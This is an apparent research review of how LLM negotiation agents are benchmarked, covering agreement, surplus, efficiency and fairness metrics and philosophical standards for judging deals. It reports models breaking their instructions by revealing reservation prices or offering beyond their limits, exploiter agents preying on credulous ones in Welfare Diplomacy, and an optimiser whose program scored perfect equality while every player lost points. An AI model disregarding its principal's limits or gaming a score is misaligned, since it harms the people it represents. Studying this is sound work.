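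When two language models bargain, either may have caused a poor result. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by testing every model against the same simulated counterpart. Its benchmark, TERMS-Bench, covers a buyer and a seller bargaining over a single price.

In each episode, the program that plays the counterpart draws a private limit (the most it will pay or the least it will accept), a level of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. Fixed formulas then determine its behaviour. It never accepts a price beyond its limit. Within the limit, it is more likely to accept an offer that is better or closer to the deadline. When it makes a counteroffer, it moves part of the way from its last offer towards its limit, with some random variation. After the first few rounds, it may walk away if the other side's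 offer is still beyond its limit. A language model, GPT-5.2, puts these decisions into words but can't change them.

Zhang and colleagues tested each of 13 models on the same 1,800 episodes. The model was the buyer in half of them and the seller in the rest. In 1,200 episodes, some price would have suited both sides, and in half of these the counterpart tended to be in more of a hurry. In the other 600, no price would have suited both. The researchers also varied how much the counterpart reacted to the model's recent offers and whether the counterpart's wording revealed its stance.

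In episodes where a deal was possible, they measured how often the model closed one and what share of the surplus it won. For example, if a seller would accept at least 40 and a buyer would pay up to 60, a model that buys at 46 wins 14 of the 20, or 0.70. An episode without a deal counts as 0, so the overall share is the agreement rate multiplied by the average share in completed deals. In episodes where no deal was possible, they measured false agreements. They also asked the models to estimate the counterpart's private facts, and recorded when a model broke the rules, for instance by offering a price worse than its own limit.

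Three simple rules served as a comparison. With each offer, they move a fixed percentage of the remaining distance towards the negotiator's limit. Under the 30 per cent rule, a buyer with a limit of 60 that has just offered 40 would offer 46 next.

| Negotiator | Agreement rate where a deal was possible | Share of surplus in completed deals | Share of surplus overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.70 | 0.69 |
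| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.2% | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Rule: concede 30 per cent | 99.9% | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Rule: concede 1 per cent | 92.2% | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Eleven of the 13 models closed at least 97 per cent of the possible deals, but their overall shares ranged from 0.52 to 0.69. The agreement rate doesn't distinguish between these models. The 30 per cent rule tied with the best of them on agreement, although its overall share was only 0.39.

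In a game over one price, any deal within the zone of agreement hands out the whole surplus. The parties can waste value only by failing to agree, so the agreement rate already measures how much joint value they secured. The other columns show how they divided it. Claude Opus 4.6 left the counterpart about 30 per cent of the surplus in an average deal, while Doubao, the weakest of the eleven by this score, came closest to an equal split. (An average near one half could also hide deals that were lopsided in both directions.)

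When no deal was possible, only one model, Qwen3.6-Plus, made any false agreements, in 0.17 per cent of cases. This is good evidence that the models can obey a numerical limit in their instructions. It is weaker evidence of whether two AI agents would know when to walk away, because the counterpart never breaches its own limit. If the model must not sell for less than 60 and the counterpart will pay at most 50, they can agree only if the model goes at least 10 below its limit. GPT-4o mini also made no false agreements, but it missed almost half of the possible deals.

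Some models offered prices worse than their own limits. GLM-5.1 did so in some episodes without a zone of agreement, but the counterpart rejected the offers because they were still beyond its own limit. Another accommodating language model as the counterpart might have accepted one.

Agents may also find it harder to respect a limit that they have to work out themselves. In another test, Zhang and colleagues had models buy stock for resale and account for delivery costs and overheads. GPT-4o mini walked away from 66 per cent of these negotiations, and still lost money on 32.6 per cent of the purchases it made. GPT-4o mini is a weak model by current standards, but the much stronger models in ContractSim also signed harmful contracts when they had to estimate what a contract was worth. In Liang and Xu's supply-chain test, where the prompt included the payoff formulas, the strongest models never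 signed a contract that lost money for either side.

The price results held up fairly well when Zhang and colleagues moved from the artificial setting to prices based on the histories of 831 Amazon products. Eleven models finished in nearly the same order. But the counterpart was still the same program, which may not concede the way a person or another model would.

### Who gives way

All 13 models won less from a counterpart whose wording revealed its stance than from one that behaved the same way but spoke neutrally. The extra information should have helped, or at least done no harm. The loss ranged from 0.01 to 0.06 of the surplus, and for four models it could have been due to chance. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly wording led the models to concede too much and that pressure made them negotiate less well. A model's share may therefore depend partly on the other side's tone.

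Comparisons of older models with people also suggest that language models tend to give way. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, groups of three people traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each of them, and groups of three copies of a model played the same games. The people usually asked for about as many chips as they offered. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro often proposed trades that would gain them little or lose them money, and sometimes offered as many as five chips for one.

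Players can check that a trade is one chip for one without knowing each other's private values, but such a trade doesn't guarantee equal gains. In one game, a player who valued red chips at $0.10 and blue chips at $0.30 gained $1.80 by swapping nine red for nine blue. The other player's gain depended on values that nobody else could see.

In the game with three colours, groups of people captured 59 per cent of the largest possible total gain and GPT-4o groups captured 62 per cent. The totals are close because a concession only moves value from one player to another, and in the GPT-4o groups the player who benefited was also a generous model. The test included no games between people and models, so it doesn't show how much the models would have lost to someone who bargained harder. Specially written programs that asked for more chips than they offered captured the most, between 74 and 80 per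 cent, even though the other players, copies of the same program, often rejected their offers.

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and newer models may be less generous. In TERMS-Bench, every model except GPT-4o mini won more than half of the surplus. This fits the Cooperative AI Foundation's prediction that developers would make their agents harder to exploit, but the opponent in TERMS-Bench was a program that concedes by formula, which may be easier to negotiate against than a person.

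Which side gives way can also depend on who is buying and who is selling. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared four small OpenAI models in a simulated house sale with earlier data from people who had negotiated the same sale. The seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. The median price among people was $230,000, which divides the gain equally. Each model negotiated with itself 100 times. The median price was $225,000 for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini, which gives the buyer the entire gain. It was $226,300 for o4-mini and $228,500 for GPT-4.1 nano.

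The two sides were equally capable in these negotiations, so a stronger model can't have been exploiting a weaker one. Prices were low partly because sellers using three of the four models often revealed their minimum early, despite instructions not to. Bargaining power made little difference. When Shah and colleagues gave one side a better alternative and more time, and provided details of the house, the median price for GPT-4o mini stayed at $225,000. For GPT-4.1 nano it was $235,000 whether the seller or the buyer had the advantage. All of these prices are efficient, and none leaves either side worse off than walking away, so they can be criticized only as unfair.

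Sellers did worse in the car sales too. Without information about each other, buyers scored 0.650 on average and sellers 0.446. When Cosentino and colleagues told only the seller what the buyer wanted, the buyer's score rose to 0.719 and the seller's fell to 0.402. The agents' written reasoning usually described the other side's priorities correctly, but the sellers used the information to please the buyer without asking for much in return. When the two sides wanted different options, such as the model of car or type of warranty, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91 per cent of cases. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got almost the same price as those who didn't.

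The final price in these sales depended only weakly on how much either side cared about price, and much more on the first price proposed. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, found the same pattern when models bargained with copies of themselves. The correlation between the opening price and the final one was about 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 1 would mean the opening price predicted the final price exactly. Sellers' costs ranged from 20 to 40, but many sellers opened at 50 whatever their cost.

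Suppose the price then stays at 50. A seller with a cost of 40 and a buyer who values the item at 60 gain 10 each. If the seller's cost is 20, the seller gains 30 and the buyer still gains 10. If the cost is 40 and the buyer's value is 80, the buyer gains 30 and the seller gains 10. These splits depend on how far each side's private value happens to be from a round number, not on a rule of fairness or a difference in bargaining skill.

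The models chose their own opening prices in both tests, so the correlations don't prove that the opening caused the result. Whatever led a seller to open high may also have led it to hold out later. An experiment that set the opening price at random would separate the two explanations.

Some models also gain at the expense of others. Ríos and colleagues had six models play each other as buyer and seller, with a cost of 40 to the seller and a value of 60 to the buyer. Each model played 120 games in each role. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only one that tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles, and GPT-4.1 mini earned little in either. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the second-best seller but a poor buyer. The two sides were dividing a fixed gain of 20, so anything one model won beyond an equal share came from the other's principal.

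General ability is an unreliable guide to how well a model bargains. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini had similar scores on general benchmarks, yet one did far better than the other at bargaining. In TERMS-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 won a larger share than its successor, Claude Opus 4.7 (0.69 against 0.66), and Gemma 4 31B won more than GPT-5.5 (0.64 against 0.61). A principal therefore has to test an agent's bargaining directly, preferably in the role it will play.

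### Prompts and real principals

None of the models in these tests bargained for a real person or with real money, although the people who traded chips did keep what they earned. An experiment by Imas and colleagues came closer to real delegation. According to *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, people in an experimental marketplace wrote prompts for AI agents, which then negotiated for them. The outcomes varied more than when people negotiated with each other directly. A test that gives every agent the same prompt would miss this variation, and a model's average score may be a poor guide to what a particular person would get by using it.

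The effect of a prompt also seems to depend on what it asks for. One added instruction made the models in ContractSim much more likely to keep their contracts. Prompts meant to improve bargaining achieved less. Cosentino and colleagues' trading template did not make deals more efficient, and asking GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to compare several proposals before choosing one did little to increase their gains in the chip game. The researchers tried only a few prompts in each case, so a better one might still help, but a principal can't count on making a negotiator more efficient by telling it to look for better trades.

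## What common negotiation scores reward

To compare agents, a principal has to reduce many negotiations to a few scores, and each score reflects one standard more than the others. Counting agreements measures how well an agent avoids breakdown, adding up the two sides' gains measures efficiency, and comparing those gains measures fairness. An agent can raise one score in ways that lower another.

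### Agreement rates and averages over closed deals

Suppose an agent negotiates 100 times, a zone of agreement exists in 70 of the cases, and each side knows what the other would accept. The right agreement rate is then 70 per cent. An agent that signs anything scores 100 per cent, although its deals in the 30 cases with no zone of agreement each leave at least one party worse off than walking away.

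Rewarding agents for coming close to 70 per cent wouldn't solve the problem. An agent that signs 50 of the 70 good deals and 20 of the 30 bad ones also agrees 70 per cent of the time, but it has made 40 mistakes. The evaluator has to count missed deals and false agreements separately, as Zhang and colleagues did in TERMS-Bench. The target rate is also lower when the parties have private information. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's sale, it falls from 50 to 28 per cent.

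Albayaydh and Zhao define "negotiation success" as reaching agreement before a deadline, and treat efficiency and the protection of each side's outside option as separate properties. By this definition, both models they tested succeeded every time when they had to make offers through a structured protocol. In free conversation, they succeeded about 97 and 93 per cent of the time. An earlier count had shown a much larger gap because the program that looked for agreements in the transcripts made errors, so even the simplest score needs checking by hand. A protocol that made bad deals easier to sign would also raise this score.

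Another common score is the average value of the deals an agent closes. Suppose a tough agent closes half of its possible deals and wins 0.9 of the surplus in each, while an accommodating agent closes all of them and wins 0.5. The tough agent scores far higher, but only because the average leaves out its failed negotiations. If each failure counts as zero, the tough agent averages 0.45 and the accommodating one 0.5.

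This corrected average still measures only one side's gain. If the tough agent closed 60 per cent of its deals, it would average 0.54 and come out ahead, although the two sides would lose 40 per cent of the joint surplus and its counterparts would average 0.06. That result might satisfy the agent's principal, but not anyone who has to deal with such agents.

When no deal is worth having, the best possible score is zero, so the average score depends on how many such cases the test contains. The evaluator also has to record losses from bad deals as negative numbers. If losses count as zero, an agent that accepts every deal isn't penalized for the bad ones.

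### Total welfare, equality and peace

The lopsided deal came first in the patent example because a total doesn't depend on how the gains are divided. An equality measure depends only on the division, so walking away with 2 each scores the same as the full licence with 6 each.

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, argued that no single number could adequately describe a group whose members' interests partly conflict. They reported four:

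- **Efficiency** is the group's total reward per time step.
- **Equality** is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality.
- **Sustainability** is the average time at which agents collect their rewards, which is later if resources last longer.
- **Peace** is the average number of agents that are free to act, because no other agent has forced them out of play.

In one experiment, agents learned by trial and error to collect apples. Apples grow back faster when more are left nearby, and if agents strip an area bare, nothing grows there until the game restarts. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent for 25 steps.

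The measures moved in different directions during training. For about 900 games, apples were plentiful, and peace rose as agents found no use for the beam. Then the agents became so good at harvesting that they exhausted the apples early in each game. At the low point, they collected less than half as many as they had when moving at random. After about 1,500 games, efficiency and sustainability began to recover and ended slightly above their original levels, while peace fell steadily. The agents had learned to remove each other, and with fewer of them in play the apples had time to grow back. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, agents often used up the apples before the game ended.

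Conflict helped efficiency here only because the agents hadn't learned restraint, which would have left more apples on the trees without fighting. Coe similarly argues that war can be better than the kind of peace the parties can actually keep. The agents also fought too much. Late in training, each agent did better by using the beam whatever the others did, but the average reward was highest when seven agents never used it.

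Equality could also fall. On maps where walls made an area easy to guard, the first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the rewards for a long time.

Later researchers have kept these measures. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) used them in Cleanup, a game in which ten players collect apples that grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river. A player gains 1 point for each apple collected and loses 1 for each act of cleaning. One language model wrote a program to control all ten players, and an AI coding agent repeatedly revised the model's prompts and tools.

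With Gemini 3.1 Pro writing the programs and total reward as the goal, the group earned 3.20 points per step, but the worst-off player finished 211 points down after 1,000 steps. When the goal was to help the worst-off player, the group earned 3.16 points per step and that player finished 290 points up. An evaluator who looked only at the totals would see almost no difference. Gemini's total barely fell because its programs made the players take turns at cleaning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had more trouble writing such programs, and its total fell from 3.12 to 2.57 under the fairer goal. Each result is an average of only two runs.

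In one of Gallego's experiments, an automatic prompt optimiser meant to help the worst-off player produced a program under which every player cleaned and none ate. The group lost 2.87 points per step, or 287 per player over the game, yet its equality score was a perfect 1.00.

Unequal losses can score even better than that. The formula divides the differences between players by the group's total, so if two players lose 1 and 3 points, the negative total pushes the equality score up to 1.25. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) describes its version of the measure as running from 0 to 1, which holds only if nobody has a negative reward. That version does correct a smaller flaw in the 2017 formula by scoring a two-player deal that gives everything to one side as 0 instead of 0.5.

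The separate measures have also been useful as feedback. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) compared language models that saw only the average reward of their programs with models that also saw the four measures. In Cleanup, a poor reward can mean that too few or too many players are cleaning, which call for opposite remedies. Too little cleaning lowers sustainability, while too much lowers equality, because cleaning reduces the cleaners' own reward while the others eat. With the extra measures, Gemini's total reward rose from 1.79 to 2.75 and Claude's from 1.14 to 1.37. In a game without this ambiguity, the extra measures made almost no difference. Each condition had only three runs, and their results overlapped, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

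### AgenticPay's single score

Many benchmarks still combine everything into one number because that makes models easy to rank. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does this in AgenticPay, a benchmark first released in February 2026 and later revised. It has 160 tasks in online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and apartment rental. Some have one buyer and one seller, and others have several of each. The agents negotiate over the price and other terms, such as delivery time or the length of a lease, and each has private information about what the terms are worth to it.

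The price only divides the joint surplus, so the agents can increase the surplus only through other terms, such as a return policy that is worth more to the buyer than it costs the seller. Liu and colleagues calculate the largest joint surplus any contract could achieve and express each side's gain as a fraction of it.

A valid deal earns 10 points for agreement, 10 for efficiency and up to 80 for quality. The quality score is 80 × 4 × the product of the two sides' gains, which is highest when they split the whole surplus equally. The total shrinks by 1 per cent for every round after the first. With a limit of 20 rounds, a failed negotiation scores about −2.6, as does a contract that leaves either side below its outside option.

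| Outcome | Gains of the two sides | 4 × product | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient, equal split | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 100 |
| Efficient, 90/10 split | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.36 | 48.8 |
| Equal split, 40 per cent of the surplus wasted | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.36 | 48.8 |
| Efficient, one side gets everything | 1, 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Failure | – | – | −2.6 |

All four deals in the table are first-round agreements. Every valid deal gets the 10 points for efficiency, however wasteful, so in practice they are a second bonus for agreeing. A deal that gives one side nothing leaves that side where it would have been without a deal, yet it scores almost 23 points more than a failed negotiation.

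The lopsided deal and the wasteful one tie because Nash's product multiplies the two sides' gains. Moving from the wasteful deal to the lopsided one triples one side's gain and cuts the other's to a third, so the product stays the same even though the total gain rises from 0.6 to 1. This is a reasonable compromise if each extra bit of gain matters less to a party that already has a lot. Someone who was equally likely to be on either side and cared only about the average gain would prefer the lopsided deal, which averages 0.5 per side against 0.3, while someone who knew they would get the smaller share of the lopsided deal would prefer the wasteful one.

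The tie is harder to defend when the score is used to diagnose what went wrong, because the two deals need different remedies. In the wasteful deal, the agents overlooked terms that would have given both sides 0.5, so both principals would be glad to renegotiate. In the lopsided deal, the agents found the best terms but agreed on a one-sided price, which the winning side has no reason to change. A developer can't tell from a score of 48.8 whether to teach the agent to find better trades or to hold out for a better price.

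The score also doesn't measure whether gains even out over several deals. If two principals make two deals and each wins one 90/10, both average 0.5, as they would with two fair and efficient deals. If the same principal wins both, the other averages 0.1. The average score is 48.8 in either case, because Liu and colleagues compute the product for each deal separately.

AgenticPay's bonus for agreement also works against an agent that deliberately refuses unfair offers. Suppose the other side keeps offering a 90/10 split in its own favour, and the agent accepts just under 56 per cent of the time. The other side can then expect less from this offer than the 0.5 it would get from a fair one. The agent's average score is about 26, compared with 48.8 if it always accepted. In a test of unconnected negotiations, the other side can't learn to make better offers, so the agent gains nothing by refusing.

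Competition between buyers can also lower the score. Suppose a seller has a cost of 40, one buyer would pay up to 60 and another up to 58. If the seller sells to the first buyer at 50, they share the gain of 20 equally and score 100. But the seller could get nearly 58 from the second buyer. If it uses that option to get 58 from the first, the seller gains 18 and the buyer 2, and the score falls to 48.8. AgenticPay measures each gain from the price limits, so its score leaves out the other offers available to each side.

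### What AgenticPay found

Liu and colleagues tested five models, each playing both buyer and seller. Only 0.6 to 8.2 per cent of negotiations ran out of time, but the average agreement captured 57 to 67 per cent of the largest possible joint surplus, depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best overall score, 42.3 out of 100.

At most 8.9 per cent of any model's agreements were both close to the Pareto frontier and balanced. "Close" meant within 0.05 of the frontier, and "balanced" meant that the product of the gains was at least 0.20. An efficient deal could be split as unevenly as about 72/28 and still count as balanced, so the fairness test isn't demanding. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the frontier in 21.2 per cent of its agreements and GPT-5.4 in only 14.5 per cent, but about 8 per cent of each model's agreements met both tests, because more than half of GPT-5.4's efficient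 deals were balanced, compared with about 40 per cent of Claude's.

Liu and colleagues conclude that efficiency and fairness are independent ways to fail, and their comparison shows that a model can be better at one without being better at the other. But their test of balance also depends on efficiency. If two sides each gain 0.4, they have split their gains equally, but the deal fails the test because the product of the gains is only 0.16. An equal deal passes only if it captures at least 89 per cent of the possible surplus. The smaller gain as a share of the total actually gained would be a cleaner measure of fairness.

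The low timeout rates may also make agreement look easier than it was. InternVL3-38B, the lowest scorer, had an average product of 0.044 with failures counted as zero, which is worth about 14 points. If all its negotiations had ended in valid deals, the two bonuses would have raised its average to about 33, but it scored 22.9. Timeouts account for only about 2 points of that gap. The rest probably comes from contracts that left one side worse off than no deal, which may have occurred in more than a third of its negotiations.

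The average score across models fell from 36.4 in tasks with one buyer and one seller to 30.7 in tasks with more buyers or sellers. Some of that drop could come from agents that used competition to get a better price. That can't explain all of it, at least for Gemini, because its joint surplus also fell, from 0.58 to 0.52 of the maximum, counting failures as zero.

The ranking of the models depends partly on the formula. GPT-5.4 scored 35.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 34.8, but Claude did slightly better on the plain product, the total gain and the gain of the worse-off side. GPT-5.4 scored higher because fewer of its negotiations ran out of time (3.1 against 7.5 per cent). When Liu and colleagues rescored the same contracts, assuming that each extra benefit from the non-price terms counts for less than the one before, Claude overtook Gemini on the plain product. These differences are small,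 and scores varied by about a point between runs. The gap between the three commercial models and the two open-weight ones (those whose developers publish the trained model) remained under every formula.

A score based on structured terms also misses anything the agents agree to in ordinary prose. In a small side test, a scripted buyer offered the full asking price but slipped in clauses such as a 100-year right to refunds. A seller that accepted would have looked successful on price. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-32B both consistently refused these offers.

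### High scores against copies of the same agent

Each AgenticPay model bargained with itself, so its score doesn't show how it would fare against a partner that tried to exploit it. An older benchmark, *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023), tested this directly. It adapts the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players command armies and compete for territories called supply centres. In the ordinary game, the first player to capture 18 centres wins. One player's gain is always another's loss, so every outcome is Pareto-efficient and there is no waste to measure.

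In Welfare Diplomacy, each player earns points every year equal to its number of centres minus its number of military units, and the game ends after a fixed number of years. Everyone can gain by disarming, but an unarmed player is easy to attack. In a simplified version of the game, Mukobi and colleagues proved that disarming earlier is better for all players. The resulting peace is stable only if the other players can act together to punish an attacker.

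Mukobi and colleagues scored groups by Nash welfare, the product of all the players' average points per year, with the outside option set at zero. If one player has no points, the whole score is zero, however well the other six do. Among groups made up of copies of one model, GPT-4's had the highest score, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 were the only models to beat players that moved at random. In the games they examined, the GPT-4 players occupied unclaimed centres, soon began to disband their armies and hardly ever entered each other's territory. They also bargained very little over who should get which centre. When Austria and Turkey both wanted Bulgaria, for example, Austria gave way.

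Mukobi and colleagues then replaced one or two of the players with exploiters. An exploiter behaved like a peaceful GPT-4 player until the others had largely disarmed or three years had passed. It then switched to a program trained to win ordinary Diplomacy, seized territory, and disarmed again near the end to collect its points. A single exploiter profited at the others' expense. The victims kept disarming while their neighbours attacked, and Mukobi and colleagues called them "extremely dovish and credulous". When there were two exploiters, each gained less because they had to share what they captured.

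The size of the gain is uncertain because the results come from five games per condition among copies and a single game for each set of exploiters. The exploiters also relied on a specially trained program. Prompting language models to exploit the others worked much less well, which suggests that the models of 2023 were less vulnerable to each other than to a purpose-built opponent.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides a way to test any language model on full-press Diplomacy, in which players negotiate through private messages. Under the ordinary rules, this test can show whether an agent lets others take advantage of it, but not whether a group of agents misses an outcome that would have been better for all of them.

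## Which standard should govern an evaluation

Liu and colleagues gave a lopsided deal and a wasteful one the same score, 48.8 points, and so decided how much waste is as bad as a given amount of unfairness. Publishing separate scores only postpones that decision, because someone still has to choose an agent. A standard governs an evaluation if it settles the choice when the standards disagree. Conflict avoidance, efficiency or fairness could do this, as could the interest of the principal, who bears the consequences of the agent's deals.

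### Conflict avoidance

The case for putting conflict avoidance first has three premises.

1. The worst conflicts can cost far more than the difference between any two peaceful deals.
2. Parties who disagree about what is fair can still agree that mutual ruin is bad.
3. An outsider can see whether the parties fought without knowing what either of them wanted.

The case for judging agents by whether they avoid conflict is stronger when conflict does more damage. Suppose one agent in the patent dispute always signs the wasteful equal deal, worth 4 to each company. Another signs the full licence, worth 6 to each, but sometimes ends up in court. If a lawsuit leaves each company with 0, the second agent does better on average unless it fights more than a third of the time. If a lawsuit leaves each company 1,000 in debt, the second agent does worse if it fights in more than one dispute in 503.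 Clifton expects the losses from failed bargaining to grow with the parties' capabilities, which would make disputes between powerful AI systems more like the lawsuit that leaves both companies in debt.

Clifton also describes how parties might avoid ruin without settling what is fair. Two countries that claim the same territory could draw lots for it, with the odds set by a war simulator that both trust. The odds depend on military strength, so the weaker country is no more likely to get the territory than it would have been in a war.

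Against this, agreement rates in commercial tests are already close to their ceiling, and counting agreements rewards agents that give way and penalises those that rightly refuse. The objections about the ceiling and refusal apply only to measures of breakdown. An evaluator who counts destructive conflicts doesn't penalise an agent for walking away. Agreement rates may also fall if the Cooperative AI Foundation is right that agents will become less accommodating.

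The point about giving way is harder to answer, because an agent that surrenders to every threat never fights. Clifton notes that a single dominant actor would, at first sight, make conflict less likely once it was dominant, though the full analysis is probably more complicated. An evaluator who counted only fights would have to rate domination as a success.

The count also depends on the period the evaluator covers. In September 1938 Britain, France and Italy agreed at Munich that Germany could take the Sudetenland, a part of Czechoslovakia where ethnic Germans lived. The agreement kept the peace that autumn, but in March 1939 the German army occupied Prague and the rest of the Czech lands. *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace* (Margalit, 2006) quotes Churchill's comparison of Hitler to a robber who demands one pound at gunpoint, then two, and finally settles for a little less than two and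 a promise of goodwill.

A defender of conflict avoidance can reasonably reply that giving way causes later conflicts when other parties can learn who gives way, so an evaluator who counts conflicts over a long enough period will penalise it. This reply fails in a single dispute, where surrender is the safest way to avoid a fight, so the standard needs some limit on what an agent may surrender.

Destructive conflict is also easy to recognise but hard to measure when it is rare. An agent that fights once in 503 disputes has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 500 tests without a fight.

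### Efficiency

1. If an available outcome is better for one party and worse for nobody, no party has grounds to object to it.
2. The comparison uses only each party's own preferences, so the evaluator doesn't have to decide whether a million matters more to B than to A.
3. A wasteful deal is never efficient, and a fight is efficient only if no available deal would have been better for both sides.

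Efficiency gives no reason to choose between the full licence, at (6, 6), and the lopsided deal, at (10, 3), and it permits the deal at (11, 1), which B should never sign. These gaps remain even though the last two premises seem to justify dropping conflict avoidance as a separate standard, since efficiency already covers most of it.

An evaluator can exclude (11, 1) by also requiring that every party do at least as well as it would by leaving. Economists call this requirement individual rationality. It doesn't require comparing the parties either, because B's own preference for leaving is enough to rule out (11, 1). *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) scores individual rationality, efficiency and strategic effectiveness separately. Its test also keeps binding offers separate from the agents' messages, so a program can calculate the payoffs without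 interpreting the conversation.

The choice between the full licence and the lopsided deal arises partly because the fee is fixed. If the companies could set any fee, efficiency would require A to make the product alone, leaving only the fee in dispute. Most commercial contracts include a price, so efficiency settles more of them than the original example suggests, but it never determines the price.

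The second premise is weaker in practice than in theory. Few deals lie exactly on the frontier (0.7 per cent in the test by Li and colleagues), so evaluators usually measure how far each deal falls short. Measuring that distance requires a scale for each party's payoff, and choosing the scales sets an exchange rate between the parties. Cosentino and colleagues put each side's payoff on a common scale and report the distance to the nearest efficient contract separately from the distance to Nash's solution.

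To avoid this, the evaluator can measure how much more each party could have had without making the other worse off. For the wasteful equal deal, that is 2 for A and 2 for B, each in its own units. But if one agent's deals waste mainly A's money and another's waste mainly B's, ranking the two agents still requires an exchange rate.

### Fairness

1. A deal can be peaceful and efficient and still leave the weaker party barely better off than if it had walked away.
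2. Parties will keep a deal that they consider fair even after they become strong enough to break it.
3. An agent that refuses unfair offers often enough makes them unprofitable.

Margalit illustrates the first premise with Abraham's purchase of a burial place from Ephron in the Book of Genesis. Suppose the site was worth 450 silver shekels to Abraham and 200 to Ephron. They settled on 400, so Ephron gained 200 and Abraham gained 50. Abraham had to bury his wife quickly, and Ephron could wait. Any price between 200 and 450 is a compromise in what Margalit calls the "anemic" sense. A full-blooded compromise requires both sides to make concessions and settle not too far from the middle, here 325, even if one of them could have held out for more.

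The objections to fairness are that its standards conflict and that one of them, equality, can be satisfied by harming everyone, which philosophers call the levelling-down objection. In the patent dispute, the fight leaves the companies exactly equal, at 0 each. A standard based on the worse-off party avoids this problem. Stastny and colleagues include a rule of this kind, which considers only efficient outcomes and picks the one where the worse-off player gets the most. The worse-off company gets 0 from the fight, 3 from the lopsided deal and 6 from the full licence, so anyone who judges by the worse-off company would rank the fight last. But they would also choose (6, 6) over a deal worth 100 to A and 5.9 to B, giving up 94 for A to gain 0.1 for B.

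An evaluator might try to avoid the disagreement between standards by calling a deal unfair only if every reasonable rule rejects it. The four rules for dividing the gains in the patent dispute give A between 6 and 10, so the lopsided deal just passes. But if the evaluator leaves out the utilitarian rule, on the grounds that maximising the total isn't a view about fairness, the most that any rule gives A is 7.73 and the lopsided deal fails. Efficiency couldn't decide this case, and the fairness verdict depends on which rules the evaluator admits.

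### Rawls and Margalit on peace and justice

The premise that fair deals last longer has a long history in political philosophy. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, John Rawls (1987) considered a treaty between two states whose aims conflict. Prudent negotiators write the treaty so that neither state gains by breaking it, but each remains ready to pursue its goals at the other's expense if conditions change. Rawls called this a mere modus vivendi, whose stability depends on circumstances and a balance of forces. In the sixteenth century, for example, Catholics and Protestants both held that rulers should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so any toleration they accepted would have lasted only until one side became dominant.

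Rawls hoped that a democracy could rest on something firmer, an "overlapping consensus" in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons, and would go on supporting them if their own group came to dominate. He later called this "stability for the right reasons", a phrase quoted in *Political Stability and the Need for Moral Affirmation*. If a rising state kept to an agreed division because it thought the division was right, and its rival knew this, the rival would have no reason to start a preventive war.

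Basu (2021), in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, disputes Rawls's claim that self-interest can't provide this stability. Drawing on formal models in which democracies last because following the rules is in the participants' interest, Basu argues that self-interested citizens can moderate their demands and go on complying as power shifts. If so, an unfair deal can last as long as institutions make breaking it worse for each side than keeping it. A company that comes to regret a patent licence will usually keep to it because the other side could sue. Rawls's worry has more force where no court can intervene, as between hostile states.

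Rawls was writing about citizens who share a tradition of democratic thought, and AI agents from different developers may share nothing comparable. An evaluator can still test what an agent's compliance depends on. After two agents have signed a deal, the evaluator could improve one agent's outside option and give it a chance to break the deal. An agent that then breaks it was treating it as a modus vivendi. An agent that keeps it may have moral principles or may just be following an instruction, and telling these apart would take a longer series of tests.

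Margalit is less inclined than Rawls to think that peace needs justice. Because violence requires a justification and its absence doesn't, he starts with a strong presumption in favour of peace, and thinks people may permanently give up some justice to secure it. A thought experiment illustrates how much. A state called Over-Dog attacked its neighbour Under-Dog without justification and has occupied two of its provinces, Bread and Butter, for over a generation. Under-Dog's people in Bread live under harsh military rule. Butter is nearly empty, but it contains Under-Dog's most important shrine and perhaps some natural gas. The oppression in Bread would justify a war, but the loss of Butter would not. To avoid a costly war, Over-Dog offers to return either province if Under-Dog gives up all claim to the other.

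If Under-Dog takes Bread, it frees its people but loses land that is rightfully its own. Margalit calls this a shabby compromise. Under-Dog may refuse it, but if it signs, the promise also binds later generations because lasting peace is so valuable. If Under-Dog takes Butter, it leaves its people to their oppressors. Under-Dog should not sign this rotten compromise, because it establishes or maintains a regime of cruelty and humiliation.

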